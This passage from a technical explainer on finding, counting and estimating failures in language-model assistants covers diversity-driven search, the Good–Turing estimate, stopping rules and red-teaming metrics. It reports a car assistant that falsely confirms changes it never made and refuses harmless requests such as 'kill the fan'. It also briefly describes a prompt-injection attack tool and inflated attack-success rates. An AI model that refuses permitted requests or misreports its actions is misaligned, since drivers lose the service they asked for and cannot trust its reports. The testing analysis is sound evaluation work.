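STELLAR breeds new tests from those with poor results, so it tends to keep finding similar failures. In September 2026, Sorokin and colleagues presented STELLAR-D, which adds three things to the search:

- **An archive of past failures.** A failing request enters the archive only if its embedding is more than 0.2 away from every request already there.
- **A reward for distance.** Each new test gets an extra score, equal to its distance from the nearest archived failure. The search favours tests that are far from the archive as well as tests with poor results.
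- **Fresh tests.** In each round, the search replaces some of the tests least likely to be useful with new ones. The simple version draws these at random. A greedy version draws several candidates for each place and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

Sorokin and colleagues compared these versions with plain STELLAR, random testing and combinatorial testing on five systems: the language models in the safety tests, two navigation assistants and two car-control assistants. One assistant of each kind came from BMW. They ran each method six times, for two hours each time, on each of 18 combinations of system and model.

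To measure variety, they clustered embeddings of the requests and replies together. For each comparison, they found the method with the fewest failures and drew that many at random from every method. They repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results. On the safety tests of GPT-4o, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Failures found | Cluster coverage | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
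| Plain search (STELLAR) | 216 | 58% | 0.79 |
| STELLAR-D, simple | 96 | 74% | 0.89 |
| STELLAR-D, greedy | 114 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Combinations of four features | 79 | 73% | 0.89 |
| Random testing | 77 | 76% | 0.90 |
| ASTRAL | 73 | 50% | 0.80 |

Plain search found nearly three times as many failures as random testing, but they were much less varied. Both versions of STELLAR-D found about half as many failures as plain search but regained most of the coverage it had lost.

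The coverage figures show how varied a fixed number of failures is, not how many kinds each method found in two hours. Plain search's full set of 216 failures may have covered as many clusters as random testing's 77. In the original STELLAR study, which did not use equal samples, both methods covered 93% of the clusters on GPT-4o. The two studies also grouped failures differently, so sample size may explain only part of the difference in their results. A developer who wants the longest list of faults needs the coverage of the full set, but equal samples are better for judging whether a search keeps finding the same kinds of failure.

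The next table gives averages for each system, with "diverse" standing for the greedy version of STELLAR-D.

| System | Failures, diverse | Failures, random | Coverage, plain | Coverage, diverse | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |
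| Car control, BMW | 147 | 144 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| **Average** | **111** | **84** | **72%** | **78%** | **78%** |

Average entropy was 0.85 for plain search and 0.89 for both the greedy version and random testing. The simple version of STELLAR-D was slightly behind, with 77% coverage and an entropy of 0.88.

On average, the greedy search found about a third more failures than random testing, and they were just as varied. But the advantage depended on the system. Random testing produced more varied failures on the safety tests and the open-source car-control assistant, and it found almost as many failures as the greedy search on BMW's assistant. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that the diverse and plain searches detect failures at comparable rates, but the counts for GPT-4o contradict this.

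Combinatorial testing found its least varied failures on the open-source car-control assistant. It found 57 there, more than twice as many as random testing, but they covered only 28% of the clusters. Tests can systematically cover combinations of input features and still keep triggering the same kinds of failure.

The judge's mistakes may also affect these comparisons. Random testing triggers fewer real failures, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of what it reports. If those false alarms are scattered over many topics, they make the failures found by random testing look more varied than they are.

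### Six types of failure in a car assistant

Clusters become more useful once somebody works out what their members have in common. For BMW's car-control assistant running on GPT-5, Sorokin and colleagues had a language model summarise each failure, then clustered the summaries together with the requests and replies. A BMW expert with seven years' experience reviewed 20 tests from each cluster. After merging related clusters on the expert's advice, they had six types, listed here from most to least common:

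1. **Partly ignored requests.** A driver asked for two lights off and the seat heating on low, and the assistant changed only the heating.
2. **A bias towards "off".** A driver wrote "Turn the headlights", followed by a list of reading lights, and the assistant left them all off.
3. **Unnecessary questions.** The assistant asked for confirmation instead of acting, as with the driver who wanted to "drop the temperature 25 degrees".
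4. **Unrequested changes.** The assistant also changed something the driver had not mentioned.
5. **False confirmations.** The assistant said it had made a change when it had not, as with the "blaring" headlights.
6. **Mistaken refusals.** A driver asked the assistant to "kill the fan", and it refused, probably because it took "kill" as a sign of harmful intent.

The expert considered all six types realistic. The types describe what went wrong rather than why, so one type may contain several faults. For example, the assistant might ignore part of a request because the request was too long or because one word was misspelled.

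Some of the examples are also doubtful. The request about the headlights doesn't specify "on" or "off", so the test may be invalid. The published examples of an unrequested change and a false confirmation have identical replies, and the request in the first matches the beginning of the longer request in the second. In that longer request, the driver mentions the windows and headlights that the assistant supposedly changed unasked. If both examples come from the same test, the first isn't an unrequested change.

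### Looking for new failures or exploring known ones

A tester who finds a failure can look for a different kind of failure or collect more examples of the same kind. Huang and colleagues' tool, ProbeLLM, divides its budget between these two aims. Its *macro* search writes questions on topics unlike those already tried, while its *micro* search makes small changes to an earlier question. The model that writes the questions can use web search and run Python code to establish the correct answers.

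When ProbeLLM chooses which earlier question to build on, it favours questions whose follow-ups often failed, but it also gives a bonus to those it has seldom used:

score = share of follow-ups that failed + β × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of times ProbeLLM has built on this question, *N* is the corresponding number for the question one level up in the search, and *β* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose *N* is 20 and *β* is 1. A question with 9 failures in 18 follow-ups scores 0.91, while one with no failures in 2 follow-ups scores 1.22, so ProbeLLM builds on the second question next.

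The tool then clusters the failures and has a language model describe each cluster. It gives the model typical failures from the middle of the cluster and failures from its edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Those pairs help keep the description of the weakness from being too broad.

Huang and colleagues compared the results with failures on five existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions.

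| Model tested | Clusters from benchmarks (average size) | Clusters from ProbeLLM (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 (30.3) | 10 (10.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60.3) | 19 (12.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114.0) | 11 (13.6) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25.0) | 18 (10.6) |

For Llama, ProbeLLM and the benchmarks each had about 240 clustered failures, so ProbeLLM's extra clusters did not come from a larger number of failures. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources, few clusters contained both. This may be because ProbeLLM found many new weaknesses, but the embeddings include the questions, so part of the separation could come from differences in topic and style between the generated questions and the benchmarks.

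Human reviewers' judgements partly supported the clusters. Shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, reviewers picked out the odd one 93% of the time, though they could sometimes have done so by topic, without recognising a shared fault. The grouping also changed with the settings. On average, two failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues call this stable, but at the lower end such pairs were, on average, not grouped together in nearly half the settings.

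ProbeLLM's clustering method also leaves out failures that aren't close to enough others. It left out 32% to 51% of failures for the five models with published figures. The method is especially likely to leave out a fault with only one or two examples, even if that fault is the most dangerous one in the campaign.

Across 12 models, those with higher error rates had more clusters of failures (correlation 0.86). Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the number of clusters measures the diversity of failures. However, every model received the same number of questions, so weaker models produced more failures to cluster, which could account for much of the correlation. Clustering an equal number of failures from each model would help separate the two explanations.

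### A competition between testers

The first DeepTest competition for language model testing, in 2026, combined several measures in one score. Four tools tested assistants that answer drivers' questions from a car manual, searching for questions for which an assistant left out a relevant safety warning (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026, *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*). A driver might ask how to switch on adaptive cruise control in bad weather and get instructions that don't mention that weather can interfere with it.

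Each tool had two hours per run, and the organisers averaged six runs for every combination of two assistants, two manuals and two models. The score gave equal weight to three measures:

score = (share of the manual's warnings missed + failure rate + cluster coverage) ÷ 3

The first is the share of warnings that the tool got the assistant to omit at least once. For cluster coverage, the organisers pooled the failing questions from all the tools without drawing an equal number from each. The table shows the detailed results averaged over the eight combinations.

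| Tool | Warnings missed | Failure rate | Cluster coverage | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 54% | 42% | 83% | 0.59 |
| Exida | 36% | 57% | 79% | 0.57 |
| Warnless | 42% | 43% | 81% | 0.55 |
| Random baseline | 41% | 28% | 85% | 0.51 |
| CRISP | 38% | 28% | 67% | 0.44 |

The random baseline, which asked a language model to write questions about randomly chosen warnings, had higher cluster coverage than any of the four tools. CRISP found the most failures, 898, but had the lowest coverage. ATLAS won mainly because it got the assistants to omit the most warnings. It prioritized warnings it had not yet explored, added urgency and filler words to its questions, and deleted parts of them.

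Counting warnings measures variety better here than counting clusters. The clusters depend on how similar the questions are, so a tool can reach several clusters by asking about one warning in different ways. The list of warnings comes from the manual, and every tool had access to it. But the list doesn't cover other failures, such as wrong instructions.

Averaging the three measures also hides a judgement about how much each one matters. Exida revealed far fewer missed warnings than ATLAS, but its high failure rate brought its average close to that of ATLAS. A carmaker that wants to fix as many different omissions as possible would have little reason to let a high failure rate make up for finding fewer of them.

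### Who decides what there is to find

Clusters made from pooled failures leave out anything that every tester missed. Suppose two testers examine the invented triage assistant, and both find the faults with heartburn and pregnancy. The pool has two kinds of failure, so both testers score 100%, even though the assistant also ignores blood thinners after a blow to the head. If a third tester then finds that fault, the first two drop to 67%, although their tests haven't changed. As with lists of input features, coverage figures are comparable only if they share a denominator, here the pool.

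A fixed list of failure types avoids this problem but can favour a tester built from the same list. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) runs this risk in evaluating a tool for *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI agent reads. The tool works through a taxonomy of 34 attack techniques, and the paper measures its coverage with the same taxonomy. Against one model, the tool's successful attacks covered 31 techniques, compared with 22 for the best rival.

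They labelled the techniques in every successful attack from its text alone, ignoring which technique the tool had intended to use. When they compared samples of 98 successful attacks from each tool, AutoPI's lead narrowed to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a second benchmark with only 41 scenarios, two other tools covered more techniques than AutoPI, partly because one of them combined about five techniques in a typical attack.

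Their other check measured the distances between embeddings of the attacks, without using the taxonomy. They first replaced each attack's goal with a placeholder so that different goals would not count as different techniques. AutoPI's attacks were the most varied in scenarios where a standard attack had failed. But over all scenarios, one rival's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's with one embedding model and more varied with another.

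STELLAR-D needs a similar check, because its search rewards requests whose embeddings are far apart, and its evaluation clusters embeddings that include those requests. Some of its gain in coverage may therefore come from more varied wording. To test this, experts could group a sample of each method's failures by likely cause, without knowing which method found them.

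## Estimating undiscovered failures and deciding when to stop

A tester can follow a campaign's progress on a *discovery curve*, which plots the number of kinds of failure found against the number of tests. The curve usually climbs quickly while common failures turn up and then flattens. A flat curve may mean the tester has found nearly everything, or it may mean the tester is stuck. In the campaign that asked the invented triage assistant only about chest pain, the curve stayed at one kind of failure through all 1,000 tests, although the assistant also overlooked pregnancy and ignored blood thinners.

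A curve can also look flat because each discovery takes much longer than the last. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long fuzzing campaigns on 32 programs and could identify a maximum for only one. For most of the rest, the fuzzers found about as much new code between hours 10 and 100 as between hours 1 and 10, so the curve seems to level off on a linear time axis. Coverage of the video software ffmpeg averaged 15,087 blocks of code after three hours and 15,296 after a day, a rise of only 1.4%, but reached 22,555 by the end of the week.

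Changing the tester is a check that takes little effort. If a different writing model or a longer list of features quickly turns up new kinds of failure, the old tester had stopped finding them while some remained. If nothing new appears, both testers may still be missing the same failures.

### When no test has failed

Suppose that 500 independent tests of the assistant all pass. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all *n* tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean campaign would happen only 5% of the time:

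(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 500 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%. At that rate, a service that handles a million messages a year would give 6,000 bad answers. A tester who wants to show that fewer than 1 message in 10,000 fails needs 30,000 tests without a failure.

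The 0.6% limit means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.6%, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. If the judge detects only 90% of failures, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.9 × 500), or 0.67%.

The tests also have to be independent. In the supplementary test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 answers, which would give a limit of 2.3% if they were independent. But the answers covered only four illnesses, so they are much weaker evidence about emergencies in general than answers about 128 different patients would be.

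### Estimating the chance of something new

Most campaigns do find failures, and the tester then wants to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this probability, the missing mass, is simple:

missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It works by treating each test as if it had been run after all the others. Its result would then have been new only if no other test showed the same kind of failure. If this is true of 5 tests in 500, 1% of results would have been new, and the next test should have about the same chance of showing a new kind of failure.

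Suppose a tester holds 500 random conversations with the assistant and finds 40 failures of 12 kinds.

| Times the tester saw the kind | Number of kinds | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 5 | 5 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
| 4 to 11 times | 4 | 29 |
| **Total** | **12** | **40** |

The chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure is about 5 ÷ 500, or 1%, so finding one should take about 100 more conversations. The chance that the next *failure* is of a new kind is about 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. The 1% is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to release the assistant, and the 12.5% to an engineer deciding whether to keep reading failures.

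Neither figure gives the number of kinds still to find, because a single unseen kind could account for the whole 1%, or a hundred very rare ones could share it. Estimates of that number also start from the rarest kinds found so far. The *Chao estimator*, from ecology, takes the number of kinds found and adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here it gives 12 + 5² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 16 kinds in total. Anne Chao intended it as a lower limit, because any number of extremely rare kinds could fit into the missing mass.

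Böhme brought these methods to fuzzing in *STADS* by treating test inputs as animals caught in a forest and program behaviours as their species. His central hypothesis is that the rare species already found carry almost all the information about those still undiscovered. Many fuzzing campaigns find no bugs, so he counts other behaviours, such as the paths inputs take through the code. An input that triggers the first bug would also show a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a first bug.

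### An upper bound that often fails

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction to defects encountered by people who try software before its release. If each observation is a real user's encounter with a defect, the estimate applies to future users rather than to a fuzzer's next input. The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound and proposes testing until it falls below the risk the developer will tolerate.

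They tested it on a simulated program with 20 equally common bugs:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples where the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The estimate is an upper bound only on average. With 25 encounters, it was below the true value in 47% of samples, and in those cases it would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on it.

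The 89% for 100 encounters comes almost entirely from samples in which the users had already met all 20 bugs. About 89% of samples were like this, and their true value was zero, so no estimate could have been too low. In the others, at least one bug remained, so the true value was at least 5%. The estimate would have reached 5% only if five bugs had been seen exactly once, but the average number was only 0.6. The "bound" must therefore have failed in nearly every sample that still had a bug to find.

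A proper guarantee has to allow for this scatter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use Good–Turing to study false statements by language models, and they quote a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz published in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the distance between the estimate and the true missing mass is no more than:

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ n)

For 500 conversations and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this margin is 0.002 + 2.42 × √(4.38 ÷ 500), or about 23 percentage points. The estimate of 1% becomes a range of 0 to 24%, which is useless, since only 8% of the conversations showed any failure. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 257,000 conversations.

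The margin is so wide because the guarantee holds for every mix of common and rare kinds. If the kinds occur roughly independently, the typical error is about √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) ÷ *n*, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. In the example, that is √11 ÷ 500, or 0.7 points, which suggests a range from 0 to about 2.3%. With counts this small, the range is only a rough guide, but it is more useful than either the 1% estimate alone or the guaranteed margin.

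The Good–Turing estimate is least informative when it is zero. The broad campaign of 2,000 tests against the invented assistant found 16 failures of two kinds. If each kind appeared more than once, the missing mass is estimated at zero, even though 5 in every 10,000 patients would still encounter the blood-thinner fault.

### What can distort the counts

Good–Turing assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same source. An evolutionary search such as *STELLAR* breaks this assumption. It tends to repeat failures it has already found, so few kinds of failure appear only once and the estimate is too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports the same bias in fuzzers that learn from coverage, where the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low. An engineer who relied on them would stop much too early. A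 tester can avoid the problem by running a separate random campaign and calculating the estimate from that alone.

Removing duplicates has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. If the tester in the example had kept one conversation for each of the 12 kinds of failure, every kind would appear to have occurred once. The estimated chance of a new kind would rise from 1% to 2.4% per conversation, and from 12.5% to 100% per failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas rule out public bug archives for this reason, because people usually report a bug once however many users it affects. Testers therefore have to count repeated failures before discarding them.

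One conversation can also reveal several new kinds of failure. Suppose that, of the five kinds seen only once, three came from one reply that gave the wrong urgency, the wrong dose and an invented telephone number, and the other two came from a reply in another conversation. Only two of the 500 conversations then contained a kind of failure not seen in any other, so the chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is closer to 0.4% (2/500) than to 1% (5/500).

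*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects for this by counting the tests that contain something seen only once, rather than counting each such thing. In its example, the hundredth run of a program enters a long stretch of new code, and the standard estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The corrected estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, the corrected estimate's median error was a fifth of the standard estimate's. A tester who stopped at a chosen level of risk would have wasted about seven times as much time using the standard estimate as using the corrected one.

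The estimate also depends on how the tester groups failures into kinds. If an expert decides that two of the five kinds seen once are the same, only three remain and the estimate falls to 0.6%. If the expert splits a kind seen twice into two, the number seen once rises to seven and the estimate to 1.4%. The assistant and its answers are the same in both cases. The judge's mistakes can also change the estimate, since scattered false alarms are likely to look like rare kinds of failure.

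Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* that such estimates can be unstable. They repeatedly asked nine language models to name theorems or diseases, then used a version of Good–Turing to estimate how many each model would name if asked 100 times as often. They did this for a narrow and a broad category in each subject. The broad category contains everything in the narrow one, so its total can't be smaller, but its estimate was smaller in 3 of the 18 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the method predicted 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases of every type. Good–Turing itself should be less erratic, because it predicts only the next test, which is much easier than predicting so far ahead.

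Even perfect counts cover only the messages that the tester can produce. If it never writes as a parent asking about a baby, the estimate leaves out failures with babies. Drawing the messages from a hospital's past conversations would make such gaps less likely. The estimate also gives a cosmetic fault the same weight as a missed heart attack. Repeating the calculation for dangerous failures alone can address this. If one of the five kinds seen once is dangerous, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new dangerous kind is about 0.2%.

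An estimate of undiscovered failures holds only until the next repair, because repairs change the system it describes. Suppose a tester reports that the assistant refuses to discuss medicines with pregnant patients. Once the developers correct this, the assistant may start recommending unsafe medicines, a failure that the refusals had hidden. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their bound covers hidden defects, because no more users can encounter a hidden defect than encounter the one hiding it. But if the tester has already seen the defect that hides the others several times, neither it nor the defects it hides add anything to the estimate.

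### How well the estimates have worked

Most of the evidence comes from fuzzing, and it is mixed. In *STADS*, Böhme forecast how much of an image program's code a fuzzer would reach at later times. Eight of eleven forecasts were within about 1 percentage point of the actual coverage. The worst forecast was made ten minutes into the campaign, when the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3% because one discovery led to many others.

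Estimating the total that a campaign could ever reach is harder. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues tried seven estimators, including Chao's. On small programs with a known total, all but one were within 15% on average after an initial period. On real programs, all seven produced "false peaks", meaning estimated totals that the fuzzer later passed. After one day on ffmpeg, the estimates of the maximum ranged from 15,362 to 17,237 blocks, but the fuzzer had covered 22,555 by the end of the week. In simulations with a known limit, the estimates carried almost no information about the limit until the campaign had run for about a tenth of the time needed to reach it.

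What counts as one observation, such as a message or a whole conversation, should have little effect on an estimated total. Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect when they estimated how many deliberate changes to a program its tests could detect. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) is a registered report, published before the experiment was run. It describes a plan to check the fuzzing estimators in the same way, and also on generated programs whose true totals are known.

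These studies all count pieces of code. A campaign against an assistant might find a dozen kinds of failure rather than thousands of blocks of code, and people or a clustering program have to decide what the kinds are. There is little reason to expect estimates for such a campaign to be more accurate.

### Forecasting a known failure

Sometimes the tester knows which failure to look for, such as the model telling a patient with a heart attack to wait, but hasn't seen it yet. A message can have a small chance of producing a bad reply even if the first reply is fine. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each message and use the results to forecast the highest chance among a much larger number of messages.

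Call the chance *p*. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p for the riskiest messages often shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of messages grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

| How rare the message is | −ln p | Chance of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
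| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

The tester has tried only 1,000 messages, none with more than about a 1% chance of producing a bad reply. The method forecasts that the worst of 100,000 messages would produce one about 13% of the time. It does this by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest messages after taking the logarithm of −ln p, where p is a message's chance of producing a bad reply.

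Risk can also build up when no single message is especially likely to produce a bad reply. If each of 100,000 messages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten, was too low 72% of the time. But the better method's forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very inaccurate.

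Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which researchers can read directly from a model's calculations. A bad triage reply can take thousands of forms, so a tester would have to sample many replies to each message and judge them all. Sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 messages would require 100,000 judgments. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of good replies, even a message that never produced a bad reply would appear to fail 5% of the time, hiding the small probabilities that the forecast depends on. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for a keyword. They correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

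The method also assumes that future messages come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the source changes. Forecasting complements Good–Turing, which can allow for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of but is mainly useful for the next few tests. Forecasting can be used to predict much further ahead, but only for a failure the tester has already defined.

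### Choosing a stopping rule

The simplest rule is to stop when discoveries become too rare to justify their cost. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ending a fuzzing campaign when it finds fewer than 10 new code branches in 15 minutes. For the assistant, a developer might stop after 500 conversations without a new kind of failure. The rule is a sensible way to limit spending, but it has the same weakness as a flat discovery curve.

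Another proposal is to keep testing until the number of things seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, on the theory that a fuzzer's feedback has little influence by then. In the example, five kinds were seen once and three were seen twice, so testing would continue. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) have published a plan to test whether estimates become reliable at that point, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. Until they report results, there is little basis for relying on the rule.

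Estimates also fluctuate, so a tester who checks one continually and stops the first time it drops below a threshold will often stop when it is low by chance. For example, a tester who waits for the Good–Turing estimate to reach zero could stop just after the last kind that had been seen only once happens to appear again.

A safer plan separates the search for failures from the decision to release. The developers first search as aggressively as they like and repair what they find. They then freeze the assistant and test it on a fresh random sample of realistic messages, with the sample size fixed in advance. If the hospital will tolerate a dangerous answer to at most 1 message in 1,000, then by the 3/n rule the assistant must answer 3,000 messages without giving a dangerous answer.

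If one dangerous answer appears, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ 3,000, or 0.16%, and the assistant has missed the target. The developers can fix the fault, but they then need a new sample, because the old one is no longer a fair test once they have used it to decide what to change.

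## Judging whether a new model or a new tester is better

If a new campaign finds fewer failures than the last one, either the system under test fails less often or the tester has become worse at finding failures. Developers can tell which by changing one thing at a time. Suppose an old tester and a new tester each send 1,000 messages to two versions of the invented triage assistant.

| | Old tester | New tester |
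|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40 failures | 90 failures |
| New version | 20 failures | 60 failures |

Both testers find fewer failures in the new version, so the assistant has probably improved. The new tester finds more failures in each version, so it is probably the better tester, if the extra failures are real and aren't all of one kind. But a developer who ran only the old tester on the old version and only the new tester on the new version would see failures rise from 40 to 60, and might withdraw a good update.

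### When a repair fits only the old tests

Tests that developers have already used to choose repairs can greatly exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the assistant fails 80 of 1,000 tests. In 20 of those failures it overlooks a pregnancy, and the developers repair that fault properly. For the rest, they add instructions that mention phrases from the failing messages, such as "heartburn after the gym". These instructions correct 50 more of the old tests but don't help patients who describe the same symptoms in other words. When the developers rerun the tests, the assistant fails only 10, so its measured failure rate falls from 8% to 1%.

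They then draw 1,000 fresh messages from the same source, and the new version fails 60 of them, or 6%. The repair removed about a quarter of the failures, although it appeared to remove seven-eighths on the old tests.

The fresh messages may happen to be harder or easier than the old ones, so the old version should answer them too. Suppose it fails 80. If the two versions had answered separate samples of 1,000 messages, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 2.2 percentage points, and an improvement of 2 points could be chance. Giving both versions the same messages makes the comparison more precise, because most messages get the same verdict from both. If the new version corrects 25 of the old version's failures and adds 5 of its own, the margin is:

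1.96 × √(25 + 5 − (25 − 5)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1.1 percentage points

The true improvement is then probably between 0.9 and 3.1 points. The developers also learn that the repair may have caused five new failures, which they couldn't see from the two failure rates alone.

### Fixed, held-out and fresh tests

*Fixed tests* are tests that developers rerun on every version. *Held-out tests* come from the same source at the same time as the fixed tests, but the tester hides them from the developers. The tester creates *fresh tests* after the repair.

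| Tests | Question they can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Has a known failure come back? | A repair may fit only these messages |
| Held-out | Does the repair work on messages the developers haven't seen? | They become less reliable with repeated use |
| Fresh | How often does this version fail now? | They may be harder or easier than earlier tests |

Fixed tests are still useful after a repair, because a later change can undo the repair. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tester that explores a customer-service agent through its chat window and writes a test plan that developers can rerun whenever they change the agent. One test might check that an airline's agent still asks for confirmation before cancelling a booking.

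Held-out tests can become misleading even if the developers never read them. Suppose the developers try 20 versions of the assistant, all with a true failure rate of 6%, and keep the one with the best result on 1,000 held-out tests. If the results vary independently, the winner's measured failure rate will average about 4.6%, by luck alone. The more often developers use the held-out results to choose between versions, the more they need a fresh set for the final measurement.

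Fresh tests avoid this problem, but their difficulty can change if the tester uses a new model to write them. An evolutionary search also adapts its messages to each version of the model it tests, so developers need to compare two versions on the same random sample.

### Medical models on harder questions

Models may have seen the fixed questions in public medical benchmarks during training, so a newer model could score higher because it has memorised more of the answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered such questions and checked whether newer models still did better.

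The questions came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and combined a short case with a medical image and several possible answers. The researchers selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed needed the image, then shuffled the answer options. For another test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the correct answer. A model that had memorised the original answer would get the question wrong.

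| Questions, with images | Number | GPT-4o correct | GPT-5 correct | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175 | 46.3% | 66.3% | 20.0 |
| Options shuffled | 175 | 46.9% | 70.9% | 24.0 |
| Original, from the set used for swapping | 40 | 36.7% | 83.3% | 46.7 |
| Image swapped | 40 | 41.7% | 51.7% | 10.0 |

GPT-5 kept its full advantage over the older GPT-4o when the answers were shuffled, so it had not simply learned the positions of the right answers. With swapped images, its advantage shrank from 47 points to 10. A 10-point gain on 40 questions could be chance, so this test gives much weaker evidence of improvement. Gu and colleagues conclude that the gains across model generations are real but modest.

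They also argue that newer models may be as brittle as older ones, or more so. GPT-5's score fell 32 points when the images changed, while GPT-4o's rose 5. But GPT-4o's score started much lower and had less room to fall, and GPT-5 still did better on the altered questions. The size of the drop shows how far the original score overstated a model's ability, but the score on the altered questions is more useful for choosing between models. The new images may also have been harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

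A higher score isn't always an improvement. When the researchers removed the images from the 175 questions, GPT-5 answered 37.7% correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer. Declining is better when essential evidence is missing, but ranking the models by accuracy would put GPT-5 far ahead.

Both models are now old, and testers can't tell from multiple-choice questions whether free-text advice has improved. For triage, they could add a danger sign to old cases and compare two versions of the assistant on them.

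### The number of tries behind a success rate

*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of their goals that a judge decides they achieved. A goal might be to get the model to answer a particular harmful request. People use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method is more effective. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims.

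In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89%, while an established method had 31%. But the researchers scored the established method on a single reply, whereas for the new method they collected 392 replies for each goal and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, picking a reply this way gave a success rate only modestly lower than the rate they would get by counting a goal as achieved if any of the replies succeeded.

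With that many tries, even a very weak attack usually succeeds. If each try has a 1% chance and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

The new method might still be better, but the comparison can't show that. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of tries.

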